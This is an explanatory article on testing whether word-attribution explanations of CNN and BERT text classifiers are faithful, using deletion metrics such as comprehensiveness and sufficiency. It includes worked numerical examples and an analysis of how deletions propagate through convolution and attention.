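# Token-deletion tests of explanation faithfulness in transformer and convolutional text classifiers

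## What does deleting words test about an explanation?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort film reviews into "positive" and "negative", or news stories into "sport" and "business". Most modern text classifiers are neural networks. They read a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for every class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Research on explaining these predictions often studies convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small pattern detectors along the text, and transformers, usually BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Either kind of network might output "positive, 0.93" without showing which words led to that probability.

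An attribution is the most common attempt to fill the gap. It is a list of scores, one per token, for how much each token contributed to the prediction, and an attribution method is any procedure that produces such lists. Four methods come up constantly:

- Word omission removes each token in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls.
- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random subsets of words, runs the classifier on each damaged copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.
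- Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to each token's embedding (the vector that stands for the token inside the network) and condenses it to one number.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulates such derivatives along a straight line from a neutral baseline, for text usually all-zero embeddings, to the real input. The scores then add up to the difference between the two outputs.

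Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be "absent". Users therefore need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones, which first requires defining "good".

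### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. Earlier work had often conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts reasons that the model never used.

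Jacovi and Goldberg use a made-up system to rule out testing faithfulness by asking people or by checking whether explanations help them. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight is random.

Attributions for a trained network can't be compared with the correct answer, because nobody has one. A person who could check the scores against the network's real computation would already understand that computation and would not need the scores. For the same reason, nobody can collect a labelled set of correct attributions. A linear model is an exception, since its coefficients and inputs give each contribution directly, but people use attribution methods when the model is not linear.

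Passages that human readers mark as relevant can't replace deletion tests, because they record what a person would rely on rather than what the model relies on. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured both agreement with human markings and faithfulness to the model in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked passages. For the same model on film reviews, attention weights (the weights with which the model combines its token vectors) matched the human markings better than LIME did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against 0.280, but LIME did better on both of the benchmark's deletion tests. *EvalxNLP*, a toolkit from Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), scores the two properties separately, and different methods led on each in its film-review case study.

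Serrano and Smith (2019) state explicitly in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that an explanation of a wrong prediction is still faithful if it correctly identifies what drove the error. Tests of faithfulness therefore use the class that the model predicted, whether or not it was correct.

### The logic of deletion

Researchers have no ground truth for which tokens mattered to a prediction, so they test an explanation by deleting tokens and observing the output. If a token mattered, removing it should change the output. If an attribution ranks the tokens that mattered highest, removing the top-ranked tokens should change the output a lot, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should change it little. A deletion metric is any score that measures how well an attribution meets this expectation.

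Deletion tests for text have two sources. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested image heatmaps. They overwrote small squares of pixels with random values, starting with the highest-scored square, and tracked how the classifier's output fell. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from sentences to find out which ones a model used. They also trained a second system to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the model did better without them, such as "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance".

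The experiment depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They describe erasure as a "stress test" for explanations that depend on this assumption, but they decline to endorse the assumption itself. It fails when evidence is redundant. Suppose that a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and that either word is enough for a confident positive prediction. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, even though the prediction depends on the pair. Serrano and Smith found something similar in their hierarchical models. Switching off the sentence with the most attention left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases, which they suspect is partly because evidence is repeated across the document.

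A second difficulty is that a large fall in the output could mean either that the attribution found the important tokens or that the model handles damaged text poorly. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or artefacts of altering the input, so they turned to axioms instead.

"Removing" a token can also mean several things in practice. The experimenter can:

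- delete the token, so that its neighbours close the gap and the text gets shorter;
- replace it with the unknown token, a reserved vocabulary entry for words that the model does not know;
- replace it with the mask token, a placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during its training;
- replace its embedding with a vector of zeros.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, delete tokens from the input. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, replace tokens with the mask token, or with the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, which has no mask token. Serrano and Smith leave the input unchanged and set attention weights to zero deeper in the network, where each vector may already carry information from neighbouring words. The choice of method affects the scores.

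### The metrics

The formulas below mostly follow *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022). Let $x$ be a text of $n$ tokens, $c$ the class that the model predicts for $x$, and $p_c(\cdot)$ the probability that the model gives to $c$. The class $c$ stays fixed even if the prediction later changes. An attribution ranks the tokens from most to least important as $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$. $T_k$ is the set of the top $k$ tokens, $T_{q\%}$ is the set of the top $q$ per cent, and $x \setminus T$ is the text without the tokens in $T$.

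**Comprehensiveness** is the fall in probability when the top tokens go. **Sufficiency** is the fall when only the top tokens stay:

$$\text{COMP} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{q} \big(p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus T_{q\%})\big), \qquad \text{SUFF} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{q} \big(p_c(x) - p_c(T_{q\%})\big)$$

where $q$ runs over 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. High comprehensiveness is good, because the model lost something it needed. Low sufficiency is good, because the top tokens alone nearly restore the prediction. Either can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model grew more confident after losing the supposedly important words, which is a bad sign for the attribution.

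Both metrics come from DeYoung and colleagues, who first define them for a single set of tokens. To turn a list of scores into a set, they take as many top-scoring tokens as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. They use the five percentages to avoid picking a single cut-off. They also report each metric for random scores as a reference point, since both metrics depend on the underlying model.

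**AOPC**, the area over the perturbation curve, is the general form of the average. Samek and colleagues coined the term for images. For text, Edin and colleagues write it over every removal step:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus T_k)\big)$$

DeYoung and colleagues use the same name for their average over five percentages, so two scores reported as "AOPC comprehensiveness" may be averages over quite different amounts of deletion. The ERASER formula also counts the untouched text as a sixth point, with a fall of zero, and divides by six, while Chan and colleagues divide by five. Dividing by six doesn't change the order of attributions, but it makes every comprehensiveness score a sixth smaller.

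Sufficiency has a more serious ambiguity. Edin and colleagues define it by removing tokens one at a time, starting with the lowest-scored, and averaging the resulting falls. This overlaps with the ERASER definition, because keeping the top 20% of tokens is the same as removing the bottom 80%. But ERASER never shows the model more than half of the text, while Edin and colleagues also include the early steps, when only a few low-scored words are missing.

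The two **decision-flip metrics** ignore the size of the probability change and record only whether the predicted class changes. Write $c(\cdot)$ for the class that the model predicts on a given input. The most-informative-token version asks whether deleting one token is enough, and the fraction-of-tokens version asks how many it takes:

$$\text{DFMIT} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c(x \setminus T_1) \neq c(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{DFFOT} = \min_k \frac{k}{n} \ \text{ such that } \ c(x \setminus T_k) \neq c(x)$$

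Higher DFMIT scores and lower DFFOT scores are better. Chrysostomou and Aletras report both as averages over a test set. With their best attribution method, deleting one token flipped about 14% of predictions, so DFMIT was zero for most texts. The fraction-of-tokens idea comes from Serrano and Smith, who applied it to attention weights. Some predictions never flip, however many tokens are removed. Serrano and Smith exclude those cases, while Chan and colleagues give them a score of 1, so their averages cover different sets of texts.

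The last two metrics are correlations. They use the scores themselves, which I will write $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ in descending order, where the metrics above use only the order of the tokens. With $\rho$ for the ordinary Pearson correlation:

$$\text{CORR} = -\rho\big(u,\ (p_c(x \setminus t_1),\ p_c(x \setminus t_2),\ \dots,\ p_c(x \setminus t_n))\big)$$

$$\text{MONO} = \rho\big(u,\ (p_c(x),\ p_c(x \setminus T_1),\ \dots,\ p_c(x \setminus T_{n-1}))\big)$$

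CORR removes one token at a time and puts it back before removing the next. It is high when removing the tokens with the largest scores causes the largest drops in probability. Word omission gets a CORR of 1 by construction if it uses the same removal operation as CORR, because its scores are those drops. Monotonicity (MONO) removes tokens cumulatively, starting with the most important. In reverse order, its list of probabilities shows the effect of restoring the tokens from least to most important, and each token's score is paired with the probability just after that token is restored.

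### One review, two attributions

An invented example shows how these numbers arise. A two-class classifier gives the ten-word review "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Attribution A ranks the words "superb, acting, is, and, the, moving", followed by the other four. Attribution B puts "moving" first and otherwise keeps the same order.

| Top tokens | A: word added | A: removed | A: kept alone | B: word added | B: removed | B: kept alone |
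|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 0.55 | 0.86 | moving | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | acting | 0.54 | 0.88 | superb | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 3 | is | 0.54 | 0.90 | acting | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 4 | and | 0.53 | 0.90 | is | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 5 | the | 0.53 | 0.91 | and | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| 6 | moving | 0.20 | 0.96 | the | 0.20 | 0.96 |

The "removed" columns give the probability of "positive" after the top tokens are deleted, and the "kept alone" columns give it when the model receives only those tokens. By the sixth row, both attributions have the same six words as their top tokens, so their probabilities match.

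With ten tokens, 1%, 5% and 10% all round up to one token, so the first row counts three times. The 20% and 50% levels are two and five tokens. A scores higher on comprehensiveness, with (3 × 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.37) / 5 = 0.356 against (3 × 0.05 + 0.55 + 0.68) / 5 = 0.276 for B.

Sufficiency for A is (3 × 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.01) / 5 = 0.026, and for B it is (3 × 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.06) / 5 = 0.098. Lower is better, so A does better again. The negative terms occur when only praise is kept, because the model's confidence is higher without "the plot drags" than it was for the whole review.

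The fraction-of-tokens metric is the share of tokens deleted when the prediction flips. With A's order, the probability immediately falls to 0.55, then stays just above one half until "moving" is deleted. The prediction flips at the sixth token, giving a score of 0.6. With B's order, it flips at the second token, giving a much better score of 0.2. The most-informative-token metric cannot distinguish the two orders because neither order's first deletion flips the prediction.

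Even comprehensiveness changes its verdict if one averages differently. Count each row from one to five tokens once, instead of counting the first row three times, and A's average fall is 0.362 against 0.504 for B. The probabilities and the two attributions are the same as before. (In a 200-word review the five percentages would fall at 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 tokens, so this particular quirk is one of short texts.)

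Which attribution is more faithful depends on the metric, because the metrics measure different facts about the model. A correctly ranks "superb" as the word that matters most on its own. B's order shows that the prediction depends on two words and changes when both are deleted.

The same conflict occurs with real classifiers. Chan and colleagues compared four attributions for a CNN's classification of "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's attribution ranked first on the fraction-of-tokens metric and last on sufficiency, while word omission's had the opposite ranks. Chan and colleagues responded by grading the metrics themselves on a property they call diagnosticity, which is how often a metric rates a real method's attribution above random scores.

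Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, doubt that better measurement alone can settle such conflicts. They construct a small model with four features and an output of 20, in which removing each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. One attribution assigns the features exactly those scores. It is perfect on infidelity, which measures how badly the scores mispredict changes in output, when features are removed one at a time. But it ranks last of three attributions on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency when each attribution names its top two features. This happens because the features interact, and removing the two with scores of 2 and 1 together lowers the output by 19.

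Every quantity in that example is exact, with no noise. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Highlighting a set of words can mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. The highlighting alone doesn't show which meaning is intended, so they say it has to be chosen according to the explanation's purpose before any words are deleted.

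## What changes inside a convolutional and a transformer classifier when a word is deleted?

Deletion metrics compare a model's output before and after a deletion, but they don't record the internal changes that produced the difference. In a small CNN, one can trace these changes by hand, and most activations often stay exactly the same. In a transformer, deleting almost any word changes almost every activation, though many of the changes are slight.

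### A one-layer CNN

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) described a text CNN with a single layer of filters, which became a common design. This CNN classifies a text in four steps.

1. The network looks up a vector for each word. Kim used vectors of 300 numbers that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. A word has the same vector in every text.
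2. Filters score short windows of neighbouring words. With three-word windows, a text of $n$ words has $n-2$ windows, and a filter gives window $i$ the score $c_i = f(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+2} + b)$. Here $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+2}$ is the three word vectors laid end to end, $\mathbf{w}$ is the filter's weights, $b$ is a constant, and $f$ is a simple function that never falls as its input rises.
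3. Max-pooling keeps each filter's largest score over all positions in the text. It discards the other scores, and also the position of the largest one.
4. A linear layer multiplies the pooled scores by learned weights and adds them up to get one score per class. A final function, the softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities.

Kim used windows of three, four and five words, with 100 filters for each width, so the linear layer receives 300 numbers regardless of the text's length.

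With three-word windows, deleting a word from the middle of the text removes the three windows that contained it. The words on either side are now adjacent, which creates two new windows. (Deleting the first or last word removes only one window and creates none.) Every other window contains the same three vectors as before, so its score stays the same. A filter's pooled value can change only if its highest-scoring window was removed or a new window scores higher.

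Suppose a text has eight words and one filter scores its six windows 0.2, 0.5, 1.8, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that deleting a single word never creates a window with the highest score, and that the highest-scoring new window after deleting both words 3 and 6 scores 0.4.

| Window | Full text | Without word 6 | Without word 3 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1–3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | gone | gone |
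| Words 2–4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | gone | gone |
| Words 3–5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | gone | gone |
| Words 4–6 | 1.6 | gone | 1.6 | gone |
| Words 5–7 | 0.3 | gone | 0.3 | gone |
| Words 6–8 | 0.1 | gone | 0.1 | gone |
| Pooled value | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Deleting word 6 doesn't change the pooled value, because the highest-scoring window doesn't contain it. Deleting word 3 removes that window, but the next-highest scores nearly as much, so the pooled value falls by only 0.2. Deleting both words lowers it by 1.4, seven times the sum of the two separate drops. The order of deletion also matters, because deleting word 6 has no effect if it goes first but lowers the value by 1.2 if word 3 is already gone.

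Deleting one word at a time can therefore miss redundant evidence in a CNN. Word omission would give word 6 a score of zero for this filter, even though word 6 is in the window that determines the filter's output when word 3 is deleted.

### What text CNNs detect

In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) trained CNNs on reviews of films, electronics and businesses, and traced every pooled value back to the window that produced it. In one example, a network with ten filters classifies a positive product review that ends "fits perfectly . very well made . nice looking and offers good protection". "Perfectly" is in the winning window of four filters. A human reader would probably mark "nice" as evidence for a positive review, but it is in none of the winning windows, so deleting it can affect the prediction only through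 the two new windows that form around the gap.

A winning window isn't always strong evidence either, because max-pooling returns a value for every filter, even when nothing in the text matches it. In the same review, six of the ten filters count towards the negative class, and each still passes on the score of its highest-scoring window, such as "good protection". Jacovi and colleagues call such windows accidental. To count them, they set each filter's threshold at the lowest value above which at least 75% of its pooled scores came from texts where the network predicted the filter's own class. They then set every pooled score below its threshold to zero. This discarded about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy on film reviews rose slightly. Some deletions therefore change a pooled value that the classifier didn't need.

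*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) describes CNNs that pass on each filter's second-highest, third-highest or another lower-ranked score instead of the highest. Accuracy varied arbitrarily with the rank chosen, and the paper concludes that a filter's largest value is not necessarily its most meaningful one. This is a reason to doubt that pooled windows make good explanations, but it doesn't affect the account of deletion, because the linear layer receives only the pooled values.

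A filter's score for a window is the sum of one term per word (before the function $f$, if the network applies one there). Each term depends on the word and its place in the window. One filter that Jacovi and colleagues examined scores "is surprisingly good" as 2.3 + 4.32 + 2.8 = 9.42 and "is not good" as 2.3 − 3.4 + 2.8 = 1.7. In this filter, "not" contributes −2.6 in the first place, −3.4 in the second and −2.49 in the third. Deleting a word moves its neighbours into different places, where different weights apply. Deleting "not" from "is not good value", for example, moves "good" from third place to second, so the new window's score is not the old score minus the term for "not".

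New windows can also contain word sequences that nobody would write, and filters can score these highly. Jacovi and colleagues compared the highest-scoring three-word sequences in real text with the highest-scoring combinations of any three words in the vocabulary. In the electronics model, the real sequences scored 30% lower on average. Training did not constrain the filters' behavior in that gap, and they suggest that inserting a few unnatural sequences into a text could cause a wrong prediction. Deletion can create such sequences by accident. The worked example's simplifying assumption that new windows never score highest after a single deletion will therefore sometimes fail, though Jacovi and colleagues did not measure how often.

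### A transformer

A BERT classifier also starts with a vector for each token. *The geometry of BERT* (2025) describes the steps that follow. The model adjusts each vector to encode the token's position in the text, and adds an artificial classification token at the start. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights. After the last layer, a small network computes the class probabilities using only the classification token's vector.

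Information moves between tokens through attention. In each layer, the model computes three vectors from every token's current vector: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. As *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) lays out the computation, token $i$ receives a weighted average of all the value vectors:

$$z_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

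where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, and the weights for each $i$ sum to one. BERT runs several such averages (called heads) side by side in every layer. It adds their combined result to the token's old vector, a step known as the residual connection, rescales the sum, and passes each vector separately through a small feed-forward network.

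Attention makes a token's vector depend on the other tokens in the text, which is called contextual encoding. *Hierarchical Shift Mixing* (2026) gives the example of "bank", whose initial vector may include both the financial and the riverside meaning. In "Because of flooding, the bank was closed", attention moves the vector towards the riverside meaning. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model called ELMo, a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variance in that word's vectors, on average. In Kim's CNN the figure is 100%, because a word has the same vector in every text.

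Deleting a word from a transformer's input removes its term from every attention average, and the remaining weights grow so that they again sum to one. The first layer outputs different vectors for the other tokens, so the second layer computes different queries, keys and values, and the changes continue through the later layers. Every word after the deleted one also moves one position to the left.

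### One attention average, worked through

A single weighted average of plain numbers is enough to show the effect of the weights summing to one. Suppose four words have weights of 4, 4, 1 and 1 before normalising, and values of 2, 2, 0 and 0. The first two words are strong evidence for the predicted class, and the last two are neutral.

| Deleted | Calculation | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
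| Nothing | 16 / 10 | 1.60 | |
| One neutral word | 16 / 9 | 1.78 | +0.18 |
| One strong word | 8 / 6 | 1.33 | −0.27 |
| One strong and one neutral word | 8 / 5 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Both strong words | 0 / 2 | 0 | −1.60 |

Deleting a neutral word raises the output, because the word added nothing to the total but diluted the other words. Deleting one strong word lowers the output by only 0.27, since much of its weight shifts to the other strong word. Deleting both strong words lowers it by 1.60, three times the sum of the separate drops. Deleting a strong word together with a neutral one has no effect, because the two changes cancel exactly. Both of these words were part of the average, whereas in the CNN example a deletion had no effect because the word was outside the winning window.

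*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues against removing tokens to study context mixing, because any change in the input vectors also changes the queries and keys, and with them the whole distribution of attention. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero and leaves the attention weights alone. In the example above, zeroing either strong word would lower the output by 0.8, zeroing both would lower it by 1.6, and zeroing a neutral word would not change it, so the effects would add exactly. The interaction between words when they are deleted from this average therefore comes entirely from renormalising the weights.

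Real attention is usually less sensitive to deletion than the example. In many heads, most of the weight falls on a token that carries little meaning, which researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large language model from Meta, goes to the artificial token at the start. Earlier researchers had seen a similar pattern in BERT. If the example includes such a token, with a weight of 40 and a value of 0, the output becomes 16/50 = 0.32. Deleting a neutral word then raises the output by 2% instead of 11%. Deleting one strong word lowers it by 0.146 and deleting both lowers it by 0.32, so the effects nearly add up.

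Barbero and colleagues argue that large models learn attention sinks because the sinks slow down mixing that would otherwise make the tokens' vectors too alike. To test this, they changed one word in a text given to Google's Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed how the vectors of the other tokens changed from layer to layer. The change spread much further when they removed the starting token.

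Deleting a word also shifts the positions of the words after it, which is a separate disturbance. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) studied models that, like BERT, learn a separate vector for each absolute position. When sentences started at a position other than zero, performance dropped noticeably across several model families and sizes, even though the words and their order had not changed. Deletion usually causes a smaller shift, of one position per deleted word, but it also changes the distances between words on either side of the gap. Replacing the word with a mask token avoids both effects. A one-layer CNN has no position vectors, and max-pooling discards the position of each window, so moving an intact window along the text does not change the pooled output.

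In each layer of BERT, every token draws on every other token, but in GPT-style models a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so deleting the last word leaves all the earlier vectors unchanged. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an updated BERT in which only every third layer covers the whole text. In the other layers, a token draws on a window of 128 tokens. That window covers most of the one-sentence film reviews that researchers often use in deletion tests. In a longer document, a deletion can still affect the vectors of distant words through the layers that cover the whole text.

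### How far do transformers mix tokens?

The formulas allow every token to influence every other, but they don't show how strongly. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated this for BERT by using gradients to measure how sensitive each token's vector at each layer is to every input token, then converting the sensitivities into shares that sum to one. Over 21,723 tokens of news text, a token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of its vector after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, the largest contributor to 30% of tokens' vectors was a different token.

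A vector can depend heavily on the context and still show clearly which word it came from. A simple linear map, followed by a search for the nearest input token in the same text, recovered 93% of the tokens from their last-layer vectors.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, reported much less mixing. They split each attention block's output exactly into a part from the token itself and a part from its context, and compared their lengths. The context's share was 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT. The shares would be 97.1% and 95.8% if computed from attention weights alone. The difference arises mostly because the residual connection carries forward each token's old vector, which is much longer than what attention adds to it.

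The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because Kobayashi and colleagues measured one layer at a time and mixing accumulates across layers. If a vector kept 81.2% of its own content in each of BERT-base's twelve layers, about 8% would remain at the end, close to the 10.7% from the gradient method. This calculation is rough, and the two methods clearly disagree about the first layer, partly because they add up the context differently. Kobayashi and colleagues sum the other tokens' contributions before measuring the length of the total, so contributions in opposite directions cancel. The gradient method measures the size of each token's influence separately and then adds the sizes, so many weak influences can add up to a large total. Kobayashi and colleagues also left out the feed-forward networks.

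How far information travels matters to a classifier, as well as how much of it travels. According to *On Identifiability in Transformers*, a token's closest neighbours contribute the most to its vector at every depth, though distant tokens contribute more in the later layers than in the early ones. The classification token, whose vector the classifier uses, is an exception to this local pattern. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) traced the output of individual attention heads back to the input words and found that context comes from positions across the text much more evenly than attention weights suggest, especially after the fourth layer. Heads mostly draw on preceding tokens in the early layers and on following tokens in the later ones. But by the later layers, the vectors of the following tokens already contain information about earlier tokens, so the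 context is spread more evenly overall.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) turns such measurements into an attribution method called ALTI. The method splits each attention block's output into one part per token, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, but scores a token's contribution by how close its part is to the full output vector. This gives a table of token-to-token contributions for each layer. Multiplying the tables together tracks each input token's contribution through all the layers, and the classification token's row in the product is the attribution.

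Ferrando and colleagues ran deletion tests on ALTI. For BERT on short film reviews, ALTI's comprehensiveness was 0.317, against 0.223 for the best version of integrated gradients. On longer film reviews, the scores were 0.308 and 0.214. Attention rollout, an older method, scored 0.074 and 0.090. It multiplies raw attention weights through the layers and assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. A better account of mixing therefore helped find the words whose removal affects the prediction.

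ALTI describes only how the model processes the complete text. It uses the attention weights computed with every word present, and deleting a word changes those weights. It also leaves out the small network that turns the classification token's final vector into probabilities, so it gives the same attribution for every class.

Value Zeroing includes the feed-forward networks. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested it on sentences in which a single word determines the grammatical form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the model has to choose between "do" and "does", and "pictures" determines the choice. In all layers, Value Zeroing showed BERT relying more on the decisive word than the other measures of mixing did. Raw attention weights identified that word less well than random scores did.

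Studies of newer GPT-style models also find that context builds up with depth. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information the vectors of Llama 3.2-1B contain after 1, 2, 4 and up to 1,024 tokens of text. In each layer, the amount grows with the length of the text until it levels off, which happens later in deeper layers. In GPT-2 Medium, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) separated each vector into a part from the token and a part from the context. The two parts point in somewhat opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35, which the paper interprets as context overwriting the token's identity. This is a single measurement on one model, and it is somewhat at odds with the finding that a linear map could recover 93% of tokens from BERT.

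### Interactions in the two models

Words interact in both transformers and CNNs, as the worked examples show. Two words interact when the effect of deleting both differs from the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. Neither model is additive, since an additive model's output is a sum of separate contributions, one per token. The two models differ in which words can change the contributions of which others.

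In the one-layer CNN, a word can affect only the windows that contain it, or that form when it goes. Max-pooling then acts as a threshold, because a change in a window's score has no effect unless it changes the maximum. Distant words can still interact, but only as substitutes, like the redundant "superb" and "brilliant" in the earlier example. If those two words are far apart, neither has any influence on the score of a window around the other. (Stacking more convolutional layers widens the windows. Two layers of width three cover five words.)

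In BERT, a word in the first line can change the vector of a word in the last line, and so change what that word contributes to the classification token. The attention average has no threshold, so small effects accumulate rather than vanish. Deleting a word therefore almost never leaves BERT's output exactly the same, but it can leave a CNN's output unchanged. How often this happens depends on the CNN's size and the text's length. A 500-word review has 1,491 windows of three, four or five words, and Kim's 300 filters can select at most 300 of them, about a fifth. A 20-word sentence has only 51 windows, so most words will probably be in a window that some filter selects.

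A CNN can have trouble capturing interactions between words even inside one window. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) measured interactions between pairs of words in film reviews. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had learned that "not" and "bad" together are positive, while a CNN with 82% accuracy failed to capture this fully. Limited window size can't explain the failure when the two words are next to each other. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) suggests another explanation. Its CNN scored a negated adjective by combining separate scores for the two words. Adding a negative score for "not" works well for "not good", but it makes "not bad" score lower than "bad".

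Attention alone doesn't solve the problem, though. In the same study, a transformer with one layer and one head also seemed to miss the negation of negative adjectives. DistilBERT has several layers and was pre-trained on a large amount of text before it was trained on film reviews, so its success with "not bad" may come as much from depth and pre-training as from attention.

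## Can one score per word describe how a transformer responds to removal?

Suppose an attribution gives "superb" a score of 1.2 and "moving" a score of 0.8. Most people would take this to mean that the output falls by 1.2 without "superb", by 0.8 without "moving", and by 2.0 without either. That reading treats the classifier as an additive model, whose output for a text $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

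where $b$ is a constant and $w(t_i)$ is the weight of token $t_i$. LIME fits a model of this kind openly. Other methods don't, but their scores invite the same reading. SHAP, for example, considers every order in which one could put the text together word by word, and scores a word by the average change in output when it joins. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full text and for an empty one.

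Whether word weights add up depends on the scale used for the classifier's output. Researchers usually choose the log odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose a classifier that is additive in log odds gives a text a score of 4, and two of its words contribute 2 each. Removing either word lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88, and removing both lowers it to 0.50. Comprehensiveness measures the fall in probability, so even for this classifier, the effect of removing both words is not the sum of their separate effects.

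### The repeated-word proof

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) proves that a transformer cannot be an additive model on the log-odds scale either. The proof considers a text that repeats one word $k$ times.

1. Every copy starts with the same vector, so every copy has the same query, key and value.
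2. All the copies match each query equally well, so each one gets an attention weight of $1/k$.
3. The average of $k$ identical value vectors is that same vector, whatever $k$ is.
4. The rest of the layer therefore receives the same input for every $k$ and gives the same output. The next layer again receives identical vectors, and the argument repeats up to the top of the network.

The transformer's output is the same for "perfect" as for "perfect perfect perfect", but an additive model's output would rise by $w(\text{perfect})$ with each copy. The two can agree only if the additive model is trivial, meaning that it is constant or depends on the first token alone. The proof also covers GPT-style models, where a token averages over itself and the copies before it, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector. It also rules out additive models that give a word a different weight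 at each position.

The proof leaves out position vectors, which real transformers have. Leemann and colleagues reply that a network could use positions to tell texts of different lengths apart, but its feed-forward part would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text. The number of texts grows exponentially with their length, whereas a two-layer network of BERT's size can match only a limited number of input-output pairs. I don't find this decisive, because the limit applies to arbitrary pairs, and a simple rule can cover any number of texts. (A list of 30,000 word weights fixes an additive model's output for every text there is.)

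The proof also leaves a gap by treating the classification token as an ordinary token. BERT places this token in front of every text, so the vectors in a real input are never all identical. If the earlier attention average includes a sink token of weight 40 and value 0, and $k$ copies of a word, each with weight 4 and value 2, the output is $2k/(10+k)$. The first copy adds 0.18 and the tenth adds 0.05, so the output does grow, but more and more slowly.

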